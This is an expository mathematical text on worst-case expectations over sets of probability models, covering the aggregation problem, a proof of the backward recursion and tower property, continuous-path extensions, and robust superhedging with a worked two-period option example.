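The essential supremum depends on which rules are in the family. El Karoui and Tan give the example of a function that equals 1 if $\omega = y$ and 0 otherwise, with both variables in $[0,1]$. Its pointwise supremum over $y$ is 1 at every $\omega$. But for each fixed $y$, the function is 0 for almost every $\omega$, so the essential supremum under Lebesgue measure is 0. Here $\omega$ can be read as the first outcome and $y$ as a second outcome that the model makes certain. The essential supremum is 0 when the family contains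 only models in which $y$ does not depend on $\omega$. Adding the rule $y = \omega$, which a rectangular set would contain, raises it to 1.

Many sets of models have no reference measure. The set of all point masses on $[0,1]$ is one example, because a probability measure can give positive probability to only countably many points. Uncertain volatility, the main example of Nutz and van Handel, is another. Volatility can be computed from a continuous price path, so models with different constant volatilities are concentrated on disjoint sets of paths. No probability measure can give positive probability to all of these sets, because there are uncountably many.

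One can still compute an essential supremum under each model separately, but the recursion needs a single function that equals each of these suprema outside a null set of the corresponding model. Finding such a function is called the *aggregation problem*, and it may have no solution. The earlier example of a graph that is not analytic shows why. The loss there is the second outcome, which can be 1 with any probability if the first outcome lies in a set $E$ and is certainly 0 otherwise. Let the first outcome have any distribution on $[0,1]$, and choose $E$ so that $E$ and its complement both have outer measure 1.

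- If the first outcome is certain to be $\omega$, the worst-case loss is 1 for $\omega$ in $E$ and 0 for any other $\omega$. A function that agrees with all the point masses must therefore be the indicator of $E$.
- If the first outcome is uniform, a measurable kernel can give 1 a positive probability only on a measurable subset of $E$. Every such subset has measure zero, so the essential supremum is 0 almost everywhere.

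The indicator of $E$ is not 0 almost everywhere, so no function agrees with both.

Nutz and van Handel define the value separately for each history, as a pointwise supremum. When the sets of models have analytic graphs and are suitably closed under conditioning and pasting, they prove that this value solves the aggregation problem: under each model $P$, it equals almost surely the essential supremum of the conditional expected losses over all models that agree with $P$ up to that time. The solution need not be Borel, however. For volatility uncertainty, they construct a bounded Borel loss for which the aggregation problem has no Borel solution. *Quasi-sure analysis, aggregation and dual representations of sublinear expectations in general spaces* (2011) also obtains aggregation without a dominating measure, but under an additional assumption on the supports of the models.

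### Borel rules against an opponent

With a fixed loss, one can choose the model for the earlier periods first and then replace a universally measurable kernel with a Borel kernel that agrees with it outside a null set of that model. This is harmless because nobody reacts to the replacement. Yu points out that it can fail in minimax problems, where an opponent responds to the decision maker's policy. One can still turn a universally measurable policy into a Borel one by giving up near-optimality in some situations, but the opponent's responses can make those situations likely.

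An extreme case shows how large the damage can be. Yu notes that some Borel sets of state–action pairs include at least one action for every state but admit no Borel policy. Let $B$ be such a set in the unit square. The decision maker observes $\omega$, which may have any distribution, then chooses an action $a$ and loses 0 if $(\omega, a) \in B$ and 1 otherwise. By the Jankov–von Neumann theorem, some universally measurable rule always picks an action in $B$, so its worst-case loss is 0.

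Every Borel rule misses $B$ for at least one $\omega$. Nature can make that $\omega$ certain, so the worst-case loss is 1. Randomising doesn't help. If a Borel randomised rule hit $B$ with positive probability at every $\omega$, conditioning it on a hit would give one that always hits. By a theorem of Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski, which Yu cites, a nonrandomised Borel rule that always hits would then exist too. So every Borel randomised rule almost surely misses at some $\omega$, and its worst-case expected loss is also 1. If the decision maker trusted one distribution of $\omega$, a Borel rule could miss $B$ only on a null set and have expected loss 0.

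Yu's minimax model excludes this by an absolute continuity condition. For any fixed policy of the controller and any starting state, all policies of the opponent must give the same null sets for what the controller observes. The opponent then cannot make an exceptional set likely, and if Borel policies exist for both sides, the controller has a Borel ε-optimal policy for each starting state. The condition rules out point masses that nature can move freely, as in the example. It also rules out uncertain volatility if the controller observes the whole price path.

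## Proof of the recursion when the loss is fixed

The value functions are upper semianalytic, so their expectations are defined, and we can use kernels to select a nearly worst model after every history. The remaining step is to combine these two facts over $T$ periods.

### The theorem

Let $\Omega_1$ be a Polish space. For every $t = 0, \dots, T-1$ and every history $\omega \in \Omega_t$, let $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ be a nonempty set of probability measures on $\Omega_1$, and suppose that the graph of each $\mathcal{P}_t$ is analytic. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of all products $P_0 \otimes \dots \otimes P_{T-1}$ of universally measurable kernels with $P_t(\omega) \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ for every $\omega$. If the loss $\xi$ is bounded and upper semianalytic, then

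$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[\xi] \;=\; V_0,$$

where $V_T = \xi$ and $V_t(\omega) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)} E_P[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)]$.

The one-step sets need not be closed or convex. Bouchard and Nutz assume convexity in their work on hedging, but the proof below doesn't use it.

### No model exceeds the recursive value

Take any model $P = P_0 \otimes \dots \otimes P_{T-1}$ in $\mathcal{P}$, and fix a time $t$ and a history $\omega \in \Omega_t$. The measure $P_t(\omega)$ is one of those over which $V_t(\omega)$ takes its supremum, so

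$$E_{P_t(\omega)}\big[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big] \le V_t(\omega).$$

Now integrate both sides over $\omega$, using the distribution that $P$ gives to the first $t$ outcomes. By Fubini's theorem, the left side becomes the expectation of $V_{t+1}$ under $P$, and therefore $E_P[V_{t+1}] \le E_P[V_t]$. Applying this for $t = T-1, T-2, \dots, 0$ gives

$$E_P[\xi] = E_P[V_T] \le E_P[V_{T-1}] \le \dots \le E_P[V_1] \le V_0.$$

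Since $P$ was arbitrary, the supremum over $\mathcal{P}$ is at most $V_0$.

Textbooks usually state Fubini's theorem for Borel functions and Borel kernels. Here neither the function nor the kernel need be Borel, but the theorem still applies because a kernel extends uniquely to the universal σ-algebras, as El Karoui and Tan recall. The inner integral is then a universally measurable function of the history, and the outer integral exists.

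### A model that comes close

For the other inequality, fix $\varepsilon > 0$. For each $t$, choose a universally measurable ε-optimal selector $P_t^\varepsilon$, as the Jankov–von Neumann theorem allows. Because the value functions are bounded, it satisfies

$$E_{P_t^\varepsilon(\omega)}\big[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big] \ge V_t(\omega) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \omega \in \Omega_t.$$

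Pasting the selectors together gives the model $P^\varepsilon = P_0^\varepsilon \otimes \dots \otimes P_{T-1}^\varepsilon$. This model belongs to $\mathcal{P}$ because the selectors are universally measurable kernels with values in the one-step sets. Membership requires nothing else, since $\mathcal{P}$ is rectangular and so no condition links the choice after one history to the choice after another.

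Integrating the last inequality under $P^\varepsilon$ gives $E_{P^\varepsilon}[V_t] \le E_{P^\varepsilon}[V_{t+1}] + \varepsilon$, and so

$$V_0 \le E_{P^\varepsilon}[V_1] + \varepsilon \le E_{P^\varepsilon}[V_2] + 2\varepsilon \le \dots \le E_{P^\varepsilon}[\xi] + T\varepsilon.$$

The model $P^\varepsilon$ therefore has an expected loss of at least $V_0 - T\varepsilon$. Letting $\varepsilon$ tend to zero completes the proof.

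The errors add rather than multiply because each selector is compared with the exact value function of the next period. With ten periods and a target error of 0.01, a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.001$ per period is enough. The bound cannot be improved in general. For example, if each of ten outcomes lies in $[0,1)$, every distribution is allowed, and the loss is the sum of the outcomes, then the worst-case loss is 10. Setting every outcome to 0.999 is within 0.001 of the supremum in each period and gives a total of 9.99, which is 0.01 below the worst case. The tolerances can differ between periods as long as they add up to the target.

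The pasted model is also nearly worst from every later point. Repeating the calculation from a history $\omega$ at time $t$ shows that its expected loss given $\omega$ is at least $V_t(\omega) - (T-t)\varepsilon$. In the ten-period problem, the error after seven periods is at most 0.003 for every history. A model known only to be nearly worst at the start need not be nearly worst later. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, switching a model to the most favourable distribution after a history of probability 0.001 lowers its initial expected loss by at most 0.001, but its expected loss given that history may then be as much as 1 below the worst case.

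### What each hypothesis does

Because $\Omega_1$ is Polish, the projection and selection theorems apply to pairs of a history and a model. The Polish structure matters more for the space of models than for the space of histories, since El Karoui and Tan prove a selection theorem in which the first space, here the space of histories, can be any measurable space.

Suppose next that some one-step set is empty. Let the first outcome be "up" or "down" with any probabilities, and suppose that no model is allowed after "up", while the worst-case loss after "down" is 2. No kernel can take values in an empty set, so $\mathcal{P}$ is empty and its supremum is $-\infty$. The recursion sets $V_1 = -\infty$ after "up" but still gives $V_0 = 2$, because the first-period model may make "down" certain. The two sides agree again if the one-step constraints need to hold only at almost every history, since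 a model that makes "down" certain then belongs to $\mathcal{P}$. This is why Nutz and van Handel can allow empty sets at histories that have probability zero under every model.

The analytic graphs make the value functions measurable and provide the selectors. They matter for the selectors even when the value functions would be measurable without them, as in the following example. Let the first outcome be uniform on $[0,1]$, and let $E$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ such that both $E$ and its complement have outer measure 1. If the first outcome lies in $E$, the decision maker allows two models for the second outcome, "certainly 0" and "certainly 1". Otherwise, the two allowed models are "certainly 0" and "certainly 2". The loss is 0 if the second outcome is 0, and 1 if not.

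The worst-case loss is 1 after every first outcome, so $V_1$ is constant and the recursion gives $V_0 = 1$. But a kernel can take the value "certainly 1" only on a measurable subset of $E$, and "certainly 2" only on a measurable subset of the complement of $E$. All such subsets have measure zero, so every model in $\mathcal{P}$ has an expected loss of 0. The recursion therefore overstates the worst case by 1, and we cannot detect this error from the value functions.

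The condition on the loss ensures that the value functions are upper semianalytic. If the loss is only universally measurable, the expectation of $V_{T-1}$ may already be undefined.

The two halves of the proof use different parts of rectangularity. The first half uses only that the conditional distributions of every model in $\mathcal{P}$ lie in the one-step sets. It therefore also holds for the coin with a fixed but unknown bias, where the recursive value of 0.75 is an upper bound for the true worst case of 0.625. The second half requires $\mathcal{P}$ to contain the pasted model, which it does not in the coin example. El Karoui and Tan divide their proof for gambling houses in the same way.

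### Changing a kernel on a null set

The selectors are universally measurable, but one may prefer a model with Borel kernels. The product $P_0 \otimes P_1$ depends on $P_1$ only through integrals with respect to $P_0$, so changing $P_1(\omega_1)$ on a $P_0$-null set of first outcomes leaves the product unchanged. We can therefore replace $P_1$ with a Borel kernel that agrees with it outside a $P_0$-null set, then $P_2$ with one that agrees with it outside a $P_0 \otimes P_1$-null set, and so on. The kernels were chosen independently of one another, but we replace them forward in time because the null sets in each period depend on the kernels from earlier periods. The resulting multi-period model is the same measure, now written with Borel kernels.

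The new kernels may take values outside the one-step sets on the exceptional histories, so we use an equivalent definition of $\mathcal{P}$ that requires the kernels to lie in these sets only at almost every history. If a measure's kernels satisfy this condition, we can replace their values at the remaining histories by those of any selector. This leaves the measure unchanged, and the modified kernels lie in the one-step sets at every history.

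The change does not affect other models, because each model has its own kernels and expected loss. But some proofs use one kernel with several measures. To prove their theorem on arbitrage, Bouchard and Nutz build three measures together, each absolutely continuous with respect to the next. They change the kernel only on a set that is null under the last measure, and therefore under all three.

We cannot change a value function on a set merely because one model assigns that set probability zero. Suppose every distribution of the first outcome on $[0,1]$ is allowed, and $V_1$ is 1 at 0.3 and 0 elsewhere. The uniform distribution assigns probability zero to 0.3, but setting $V_1(0.3) = 0$ lowers $V_0$ from 1 to 0, because another allowed distribution assigns probability 1 to 0.3.

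A change that is safe for all models must be confined to a *polar* set, meaning a set contained in a measurable set that has probability zero under every model. If two losses differ only on a polar set, they have the same expectation under each model and hence the same $V_0$. Later value functions can differ, but Nutz and van Handel show that they too differ only on a polar set. For example, if "down" is certain under every first-period model, raising the loss after "up" changes only the value of $V_1$ after "up".

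### Unbounded losses

If the loss is bounded below but not above, the theorem follows from the bounded case. We replace $\xi$ by $\min(\xi, n)$ and let $n$ tend to infinity. Under each model, the expectation of $\min(\xi, n)$ increases to that of $\xi$ by monotone convergence, and the supremum over $n$ can be interchanged with the supremum over models. Both sides of the theorem therefore increase to their values for $\xi$, which may be $+\infty$.

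Truncating large negative values does not work in the same way, since a decreasing limit and a supremum cannot always be interchanged. Suppose the set consists of one model for each $k = 1, 2, \dots$, under which the loss is $-k^2$ with probability $1/k$ and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is $-k$, so the worst-case expected loss is $-1$. If we replace all losses below $-n$ by $-n$, the expected loss tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so the worst case is 0 for every $n$.

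For a loss bounded above, one instead repeats the original proof. The value functions may then equal $-\infty$ at some histories, but any allowed measure is ε-optimal there, and all the integrals are well defined. Bouchard and Nutz obtain their total error of $T\varepsilon$ under this weaker assumption. They apply the argument to sets of pricing measures and prove only the inequality $V_0 \le \sup_P E_P[\xi]$, since their application doesn't need the reverse inequality.

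If the loss is unbounded in both directions, its positive and negative parts may both have infinite expectation. The convention $\infty - \infty = -\infty$ then gives the expected loss the value $-\infty$, so any model under which this happens has no effect on the supremum over models. This is a generous choice for someone guarding against losses, but it keeps sums of upper semianalytic functions upper semianalytic, because the sets $\{f > r\} \cap \{g > c - r\}$ used earlier for sums contain no point where $f = \infty$ and $g = -\infty$. With the opposite convention, we would have to add these points, and the result might not be analytic because $\{g = -\infty\}$ is coanalytic.

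The convention keeps the value functions in the right class, but it does not save the theorem. Suppose there is only one model. The first outcome is $n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n = 1, 2, \dots$, and the second decides by a fair coin whether the loss is $2^n$ or $-2^n$. After every first outcome the expected loss is 0, so the recursion gives $V_0 = 0$. The positive part of the loss has expectation

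$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} 2^{-n} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2^n = \infty,$$

and so does the negative part. The expected loss computed directly is therefore $-\infty$. Every function here is Borel and the outcomes are countable, so the failure comes from Fubini's theorem alone. The first half of the proof still holds in general, because a model whose expected loss is $-\infty$ cannot exceed $V_0$.

### The tower property

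Applied to the periods that remain after a history, the theorem also tells us what $V_t$ means. For $\omega \in \Omega_t$, let $\mathcal{P}_{t,T}(\omega)$ be the set of all products of kernels for periods $t+1$ to $T$ with values in the one-step sets that follow $\omega$. Write

$$\mathcal{E}_t(\xi)(\omega) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{t,T}(\omega)} E_P[\xi(\omega, \cdot)]$$

for the worst-case expectation as of $\omega$. The theorem, with $\omega$ as the starting point, gives $\mathcal{E}_t(\xi) = V_t$ at every history. For $s \le t$, the function $V_s$ also results from the recursion that starts with $V_t$ as a final loss at time $t$. Hence

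$$\mathcal{E}_s(\xi) = \mathcal{E}_s\big(\mathcal{E}_t(\xi)\big).$$

This is the tower property, which for a single model reduces to the law of iterated expectations. It lets the decision maker choose the length of a step. For example, a problem with twelve monthly periods has the same value when solved in four quarterly steps, provided each quarterly set consists of all products of models from the monthly sets.

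Another approach is to compose one-step rules, as Bartl does with a robust version of the average value at risk. In one period, the rule takes the worst-case expectation over all measures whose density with respect to some model in a given set is at most $1/\lambda$, for a level $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Composing the rule over all periods gives a worst-case expectation over the products of these one-step sets of measures. The result satisfies the tower property by construction, but it generally differs from the average value at risk of the whole loss.

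### Does the tower property require pasting?

The proof shows that pasting and conditioning imply the tower property. The converse can fail, as in the two-period tree, because removing a model that affects no worst-case value preserves the tower property but can break pasting or conditioning. Bartl finds conditions under which the tower property is equivalent to pasting and conditioning.

Consider a rule $\mathcal{E}$ for the start and a rule $\mathcal{E}_1$ for an intermediate date. Both satisfy the two continuity conditions from Bartl's representation theorem, so they are worst-case expectations over compact, convex sets, $\mathcal{P}$ for the first and $\mathcal{M}(\omega)$ after each history for the second. Assume also that the history is a continuous function of the complete outcome, and that $\mathcal{E}_1(X)$ is a Borel function of the history for every bounded continuous loss $X$.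 Let $\mathcal{P} \otimes \mathcal{M}$ be the set of models that follow some model in $\mathcal{P}$ until the intermediate date and then, after almost every history, a measurably chosen model in $\mathcal{M}(\omega)$. The theorem states that

$$\mathcal{E}(X) = \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{E}_1(X)) \text{ for every bounded upper semianalytic } X \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathcal{P} = \mathcal{P} \otimes \mathcal{M}.$$

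The proof above, applied to two stages, gives one direction. For the converse, assume the tower property. Any pasted model $R$ in $\mathcal{P} \otimes \mathcal{M}$ then satisfies $E_R[X] \le \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{E}_1(X)) = \mathcal{E}(X)$ for every bounded continuous $X$. If $R$ were outside $\mathcal{P}$, some bounded continuous loss would separate it from $\mathcal{P}$ and violate this inequality, because $\mathcal{P}$ is compact and convex. So $R$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$.

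It remains to show that the conditional distributions of each $P$ in $\mathcal{P}$ lie in the sets $\mathcal{M}(\omega)$. Suppose this fails with positive probability for some $P$. At each history where it fails, some continuous loss has a higher expectation under the conditional distribution of $P$ than under any model in $\mathcal{M}(\omega)$. Countably many losses suffice for all these histories. After subtracting suitable constants, we may assume that the chosen loss has a conditional worst case of at most 0 but a positive conditional expectation under $P$.

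Finitely many of these losses already cover a set of histories with positive probability. Let $Z$ be the first of them that works at the given history, and 0 where none does. This is a bounded loss, and its choice is measurable because the conditional worst cases are Borel. It satisfies $\mathcal{E}_1(Z) \le 0$ everywhere and $E_P[Z] > 0$. But the tower property gives

$$E_P[Z] \le \mathcal{E}(Z) = \mathcal{E}(\mathcal{E}_1(Z)) \le 0,$$

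which is a contradiction.

The coin with two possible biases illustrates the theorem. Let $\mathcal{P}$ contain the two biases and all their mixtures, and let the chance of heads on the second toss be anything from 0.25 to 0.75 after either first result. Pasting adds models that are not in $\mathcal{P}$, so the tower property must fail for some loss, such as the loss that is 1 when the tosses agree and 0 otherwise.

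Bartl's result also covers rules that penalise implausible models instead of excluding them. Such a rule has the form

$$\mathcal{E}(X) = \sup_P \big( E_P[X] - \alpha(P) \big), \qquad \alpha(P) \ge 0,$$

and a set of models is the special case in which the penalty is 0 inside the set and infinite outside. Under analogous conditions, the tower property holds exactly when the penalty of a model is the sum of two terms. One is the smallest penalty of any model with the same behaviour up to the intermediate date, and the other is the expected penalty, under the model, of its conditional distribution from then on. El Karoui and Tan use the same kind of additivity, which they call a cocycle condition, for penalties in continuous time.

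Relative entropy with respect to a reference model has this property, because the relative entropy of a joint distribution is the relative entropy of the first part plus the expected relative entropy of the rest. So an entropy penalty allows backward recursion without enlargement, but the set of all models within a fixed entropy distance does not.

### Why the losses do not form a linear space

In general, we cannot have the tower property on a class of losses that is closed under subtraction, as the bounded Borel functions are, although that would be simpler. Bartl explains why, using a problem in which the sets of models do not even depend on the history.

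Suppose there are three outcomes, each in $[0,1]$, and every distribution is allowed. The worst-case expectation after two outcomes is the supremum of the loss over the third, and the worst-case expectation after one outcome is the supremum over the other two. Suppose also that a linear class contains all bounded Borel losses and is closed under both operations. Any analytic subset $A$ of the square is the projection of a Borel subset $B$ of the cube, so the first operation maps the indicator of $B$ to the indicator of $A$. Because the class is linear and contains constants, it also contains the indicator of the complement of $A$. The second operation maps this indicator to the indicator of the complement's projection.

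This last set is the projection of a coanalytic set, and in Gödel's constructible universe some such projections are not Lebesgue measurable. The calculation then cannot continue, even if the first outcome is known to be uniformly distributed. This problem does not arise with upper semianalytic functions, because the recursion never subtracts one value function from another. Nutz and van Handel find the same problem under uncertain volatility, and show that redefining the conditional values on a polar set does not remove it.

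### Continuous paths

A price that moves continuously has no next period, so one cannot build its models from one-step sets. Nutz and van Handel start instead from sets of models for the whole future. For each time $s$ and each continuous path $\omega$, they fix a set $\mathcal{P}(s, \omega)$ of distributions for the movements after time $s$, which may depend on $\omega$ only up to time $s$. They also allow the intermediate date to be a *stopping time* $\tau$, a random time whose arrival one can recognise from the path so far, such as the first moment when the price reaches a given level. Three conditions replace the product construction:

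- **Measurability.** The set of pairs $(P, \omega)$ with $P \in \mathcal{P}(\tau, \omega)$ is analytic.
- **Invariance.** If a model is allowed at time $s$, then for almost every path under that model, its conditional distribution for the movements after $\tau$ is allowed at $\tau$.
- **Stability under pasting.** Following an allowed model up to $\tau$, and then a measurably chosen allowed model for the rest, gives an allowed model.

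Under these conditions, the conditional worst-case expectation is upper semianalytic and satisfies the tower property at every path for any two stopping times $\sigma \le \tau$. Invariance gives one inequality and stability under pasting gives the other, as conditioning and pasting did in discrete time. Since the sets describe the whole future, the proof needs only one selection, at $\tau$, so the error for a bounded loss is $\varepsilon$ rather than $T\varepsilon$.

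The selection theorem gives a universally measurable kernel, but the third condition covers only kernels that are measurable with respect to the Borel information available at $\tau$. Nutz and van Handel therefore fix the model for the time before $\tau$ and change the kernel on a null set of that model.

The theorem covers every upper semianalytic loss with values in the extended real line, which is too general. Let Brownian motion $B$ be the only model, and let the loss be $e^{B_1^2}(B_2 - B_1)$. The conditional expectation of this loss at time 1 is 0 on every path, so computing its value at time 0 in two steps gives 0. But the positive and negative parts of the loss both have infinite expectation, so computing the value directly gives $-\infty$. The proof works for losses that are bounded above or below.

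Checking the three conditions is the main work in an application. For uncertain volatility, Nutz and van Handel verify them for the family of all models under which the price is a (local) martingale and its variance rate stays in a prescribed set. That set may depend on time and on the past path, so an investor can allow for higher volatility after a sharp fall. The dependence must be measurable, but the set need not be bounded, closed or convex.

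Small differences between such sets can matter. Suppose one decision maker allows the variance rate to take only the values 1 and 2, while another allows any value from 1 to 2. Both assign the same worst-case expectation to every bounded continuous loss, at every time and on every path. But the event that the variance rate is always 3/2 has worst-case probability 0 under the first set of models and 1 under the second. The tower property holds for both sets, so it and the values of continuous losses don't determine which set is in use.

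El Karoui and Tan give a similar framework for paths that may jump. Their models are distributions of complete paths in any Polish space, and a model allowed at time $t$ after a path $\omega$ must give probability 1 to the paths that agree with $\omega$ up to $t$. If the sets of allowed models have a graph that is analytic jointly in time, path and model, and are stable under conditioning and pasting, then the tower property holds for upper semianalytic functions bounded below. They state it for a controller who maximises a reward, and nature maximises the loss here, so no change of sign is needed.

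They also cover problems in which the maximiser decides when to stop, by adding the stopping time to the path as an extra coordinate. In the worst-case reading, nature is the maximiser and chooses when the loss occurs.

If two families of sets are stable under conditioning and pasting, so is their intersection. One can therefore impose requirements one at a time, such as a bound on volatility and then a bound on the size of jumps, as long as some model satisfies both after every history. The union of two stable families need not be stable. For example, each bias of the coin alone gives a rectangular set with a single model, but the set containing both models is not rectangular.

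## A worked application: the cheapest hedge without a reference model

A bank that sells an option must pay a random amount later, and it can trade in the meantime to prepare. Bouchard and Nutz ask for the smallest starting capital with which trading covers the payment whichever model in the set is right. Their superhedging theorem shows that this capital is the worst-case expectation of the payment over a different set of models. Because the payment is a fixed loss, each step needs only a supremum, with no infimum over the bank's trades in that period.

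### Hedges and martingale measures

Let $S_t(\omega)$ be the price of a stock after the history $\omega$ at time $t$, in units that make the return on cash zero. (With several stocks, prices and holdings are vectors.) A trading strategy $H$ chooses a holding $H_{t+1}(\omega)$ after each history, as a universally measurable function of $\omega$. The holding may be negative. If the bank owes $\xi$ at time $T$, its cheapest hedge costs

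$$\pi(\xi) = \inf\Big\{ x : x + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H_{t+1}(S_{t+1} - S_t) \ge \xi \ \text{ quasi-surely, for some } H \Big\}.$$

"Quasi-surely" means outside a polar set, so the cost depends only on which events $\mathcal{P}$ rules out, not on the probabilities that its models give to other events.

A *martingale measure* is a probability measure under which the expected price change is zero after almost every history. Let $\mathcal{Q}$ be the set of martingale measures that are absolutely continuous with respect to some model in $\mathcal{P}$. Leaving integrability aside, trading has an expected gain of zero under every such $Q$, so any capital $x$ that covers $\xi$ satisfies $x \ge E_Q[\xi]$. The superhedging theorem states that this bound is exact:

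$$\pi(\xi) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} E_Q[\xi].$$

The theorem also states that some strategy achieves the cost $\pi(\xi)$. It requires an upper semianalytic claim, convex one-step sets with analytic graphs, Borel measurable prices and a market without arbitrage. *Superreplication under Model Uncertainty in Discrete Time* (2013) had already proved that an optimal hedge exists for a single stock, but its dual formula used abstract linear prices that might not come from martingale measures.

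### No arbitrage, globally and at each node

Under Bouchard and Nutz's no-arbitrage condition, a strategy that starts with nothing and quasi-surely doesn't lose must quasi-surely gain nothing. Individual models in the set may still violate the condition. For example, a model in which the price is certain to rise guarantees a profit from buying the stock, but if the price is certain to fall under another model in the set, buying could lose money.

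Blanchard and Carassus (2019) show in *No-arbitrage with multiple-priors in discrete time* that the condition is equivalent to several earlier ones. According to Boistard, Carassus and Issaoui (2025), in *Robust No-Arbitrage under Projective Determinacy*, one equivalent condition is that some subset of $\mathcal{P}$ contains only arbitrage-free models and has the same polar sets as $\mathcal{P}$.

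The condition holds over many periods exactly when it holds in the one-period market at every node outside a polar set. Suppose the price can't fall after reaching exactly 120, but may rise. If some model gives the price 120 positive probability, buying at 120 is an arbitrage. If every model gives the first price a density, the node is polar, so it doesn't violate the condition.

One direction of the proof builds an arbitrage from bad nodes. If these nodes have positive probability under some model, the Jankov–von Neumann theorem lets us measurably choose a holding that never loses at them and a model under which it may gain. Trading only at these nodes is then an arbitrage in the whole market.

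For the converse, Boistard and colleagues use induction on the number of periods, under an extra axiom of set theory. If a strategy's final wealth is never negative, its wealth just before the last period can't be negative either, because the last trade would then have to make a sure profit, which would be an arbitrage at that node. By the induction hypothesis, this earlier wealth is zero. The last trade therefore can't lose, so it can't gain either, since that would also be an arbitrage. All these statements hold outside polar sets. Bouchard and Nutz avoid the axiom by constructing martingale measures instead.

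This equivalence allows a proof to work one period at a time. Bouchard and Nutz (2018) point out in *Consistent Price Systems under Model Uncertainty* that it can fail when trading is costly. For such markets, they therefore require instead that a position that isn't solvent today not be certain to be solvent tomorrow.

### Two periods with numbers

A stock costs 100, and its price moves by at most 20 in each of two periods. At a price $s$, the bank allows every distribution of the next price on the interval from $s-20$ to $s+20$. It has sold an option that pays any excess of the final price over 110.

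The assumptions are easy to check. A lemma in *The robust superreplication problem* (Carassus, Obłój and Wiesel, 2018) shows that one-step sets defined by a closed range of prices have a Borel graph if the range varies measurably with the history. There is no arbitrage, because the price can both rise and fall at every node. Since the models include point masses, covering the claim quasi-surely means covering it on every allowed path. *A unified Framework for Robust Modelling of Financial Markets in discrete time* (2018) uses the same connection to derive a superhedging theorem for an analytic set of paths from the quasi-sure theorem.

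In each period, the bank needs a straight line in the next price that lies on or above the next value function over the whole range. The slope of the line is the holding, and its height at the current price is the capital required. Each value function here is convex, so the cheapest line joins its values at the two ends of the range. Under the corresponding worst-case martingale measure, the price moves up or down by 20 with equal probability.

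| Node | Value after +20 | Value after −20 | Capital needed | Holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time 1, price 120 | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Time 1, price 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Time 1, price 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, price 100 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 | 0.375 |

More generally, at a first-period price $s$ between 80 and 120, the capital needed is $V_1(s) = \max(s-90,\,0)/2$ and the holding is $\max(s-90,\,0)/40$.

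To check the hedge, suppose the bank starts with 7.5 and holds 0.375 units. If the price rises to 120, the bank has $7.5 + 0.375 \times 20 = 15$, exactly what it needs. It then holds 0.75 units. If the price reaches 140, the bank ends with 30, which is what the claim pays. If the price falls back to 100, the bank ends with 0 and owes nothing. If the price first falls to 80 instead, the bank has nothing left, but it owes nothing because the final price can't exceed 100.

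No smaller amount is enough. Under the martingale measure with equal chances of +20 and −20, the price reaches 140 with probability 1/4. The claim pays 30 in that case and nothing otherwise, so its expectation is $30/4 = 7.5$.

A surplus arises whenever the price makes less than a full move. If the price is still 100 after the first period, the bank has 7.5 but needs only 5, so it can withdraw 2.5 and continue with 0.25 units. If the price then ends at 110, the hedge is worth $5 + 0.25 \times 10 = 7.5$ and the claim pays nothing, so the total surplus is 10. The first-period surplus is largest, at 3.75, if the price falls to 90.

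If the bank leaves the 2.5 in the hedge, any holding from 0.125 to 0.375 covers the claim in the second period, so the bank need not trade. The cheapest hedge is therefore not always unique. Carassus and colleagues treat withdrawals as part of the strategy and prove that there is a hedge whose capital is, quasi-surely, no greater than that of any other hedge at every time. This hedge's capital at time $t$ is the value $V_t$ from the recursion.

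Bouchard and Nutz prove a more general decomposition. If an integrable, upper semianalytic value process never rises in conditional expectation under any martingale measure in $\mathcal{Q}$, it equals its starting value plus trading gains minus accumulated withdrawals.

### What the price depends on

The cost of 7.5 depends only on the range of moves. For continuous claims and ranges like these, Carassus and colleagues prove that a single model has the same superhedging price as the whole set if it gives positive probability to every open part of each range. A sure hedge would therefore still cost 7.5 if the moves were known to be independent and uniform on [−20, 20], although the expected payment under that model is only about 2.81. The two prices can differ for discontinuous claims. A claim that pays 1 if the final price is exactly 100 costs 1 to hedge against all the models but nothing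 under the uniform one.

Narrowing the range to moves of at most 10 would lower the cost of the option from 7.5 to 2.5. The payoff is convex, so the widest moves are the worst case. The same holds for convex claims under uncertain volatility, where the hedge costs as much as replication at the highest allowed volatility. *Super-replication with nonlinear transaction costs and volatility uncertainty* (2014) restates this result and extends it to markets with trading costs.

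For other claims, the worst distribution may put weight on prices inside the range. Suppose one period is left, the price is 100, and the claim pays 1 if the final price is at least 110. The cheapest line above this payoff passes through 0 at a price of 80 and 1 at 110, so the hedge costs 2/3 and holds 1/30 of a unit. The worst martingale measure puts probability 2/3 on 110 and 1/3 on 80. If the claim pays only when the price is strictly above 110, the cheapest hedge still exists and still costs 2/3, but no martingale measure attains that value.

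In general, Carassus and colleagues obtain the capital needed today by evaluating the *concave envelope* of the next value function at today's price. This envelope is the lowest concave function that lies above the value function at the possible next prices.

The cost of a hedge is an upper bound on the option's price. Bouchard and Nutz show that if trading can't reproduce a claim exactly, its arbitrage-free prices form an open interval from the smallest to the largest expectation over $\mathcal{Q}$. Here that interval is $(0, 7.5)$. It excludes 7.5 because a seller who received that price could hedge without risk and still keep a surplus on some paths.

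### The one-period theorem

The general proof starts with a single period and a fixed history. Each measure that is absolutely continuous with respect to some model in the one-step set and has finite expectations gives a pair consisting of the expected price change and the expected payment. These pairs form a convex set in the plane. If this set were a positive distance from the point $(0, \pi(\xi))$, a line would separate the two, and this line would yield either a hedge cheaper than $\pi(\xi)$ or an arbitrage.

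Some measures therefore come arbitrarily close to that point. Their expected price change may not be zero, but we can make it zero by mixing in a small weight on a measure whose expected change is in the opposite direction. The no-arbitrage condition guarantees that such a measure exists.

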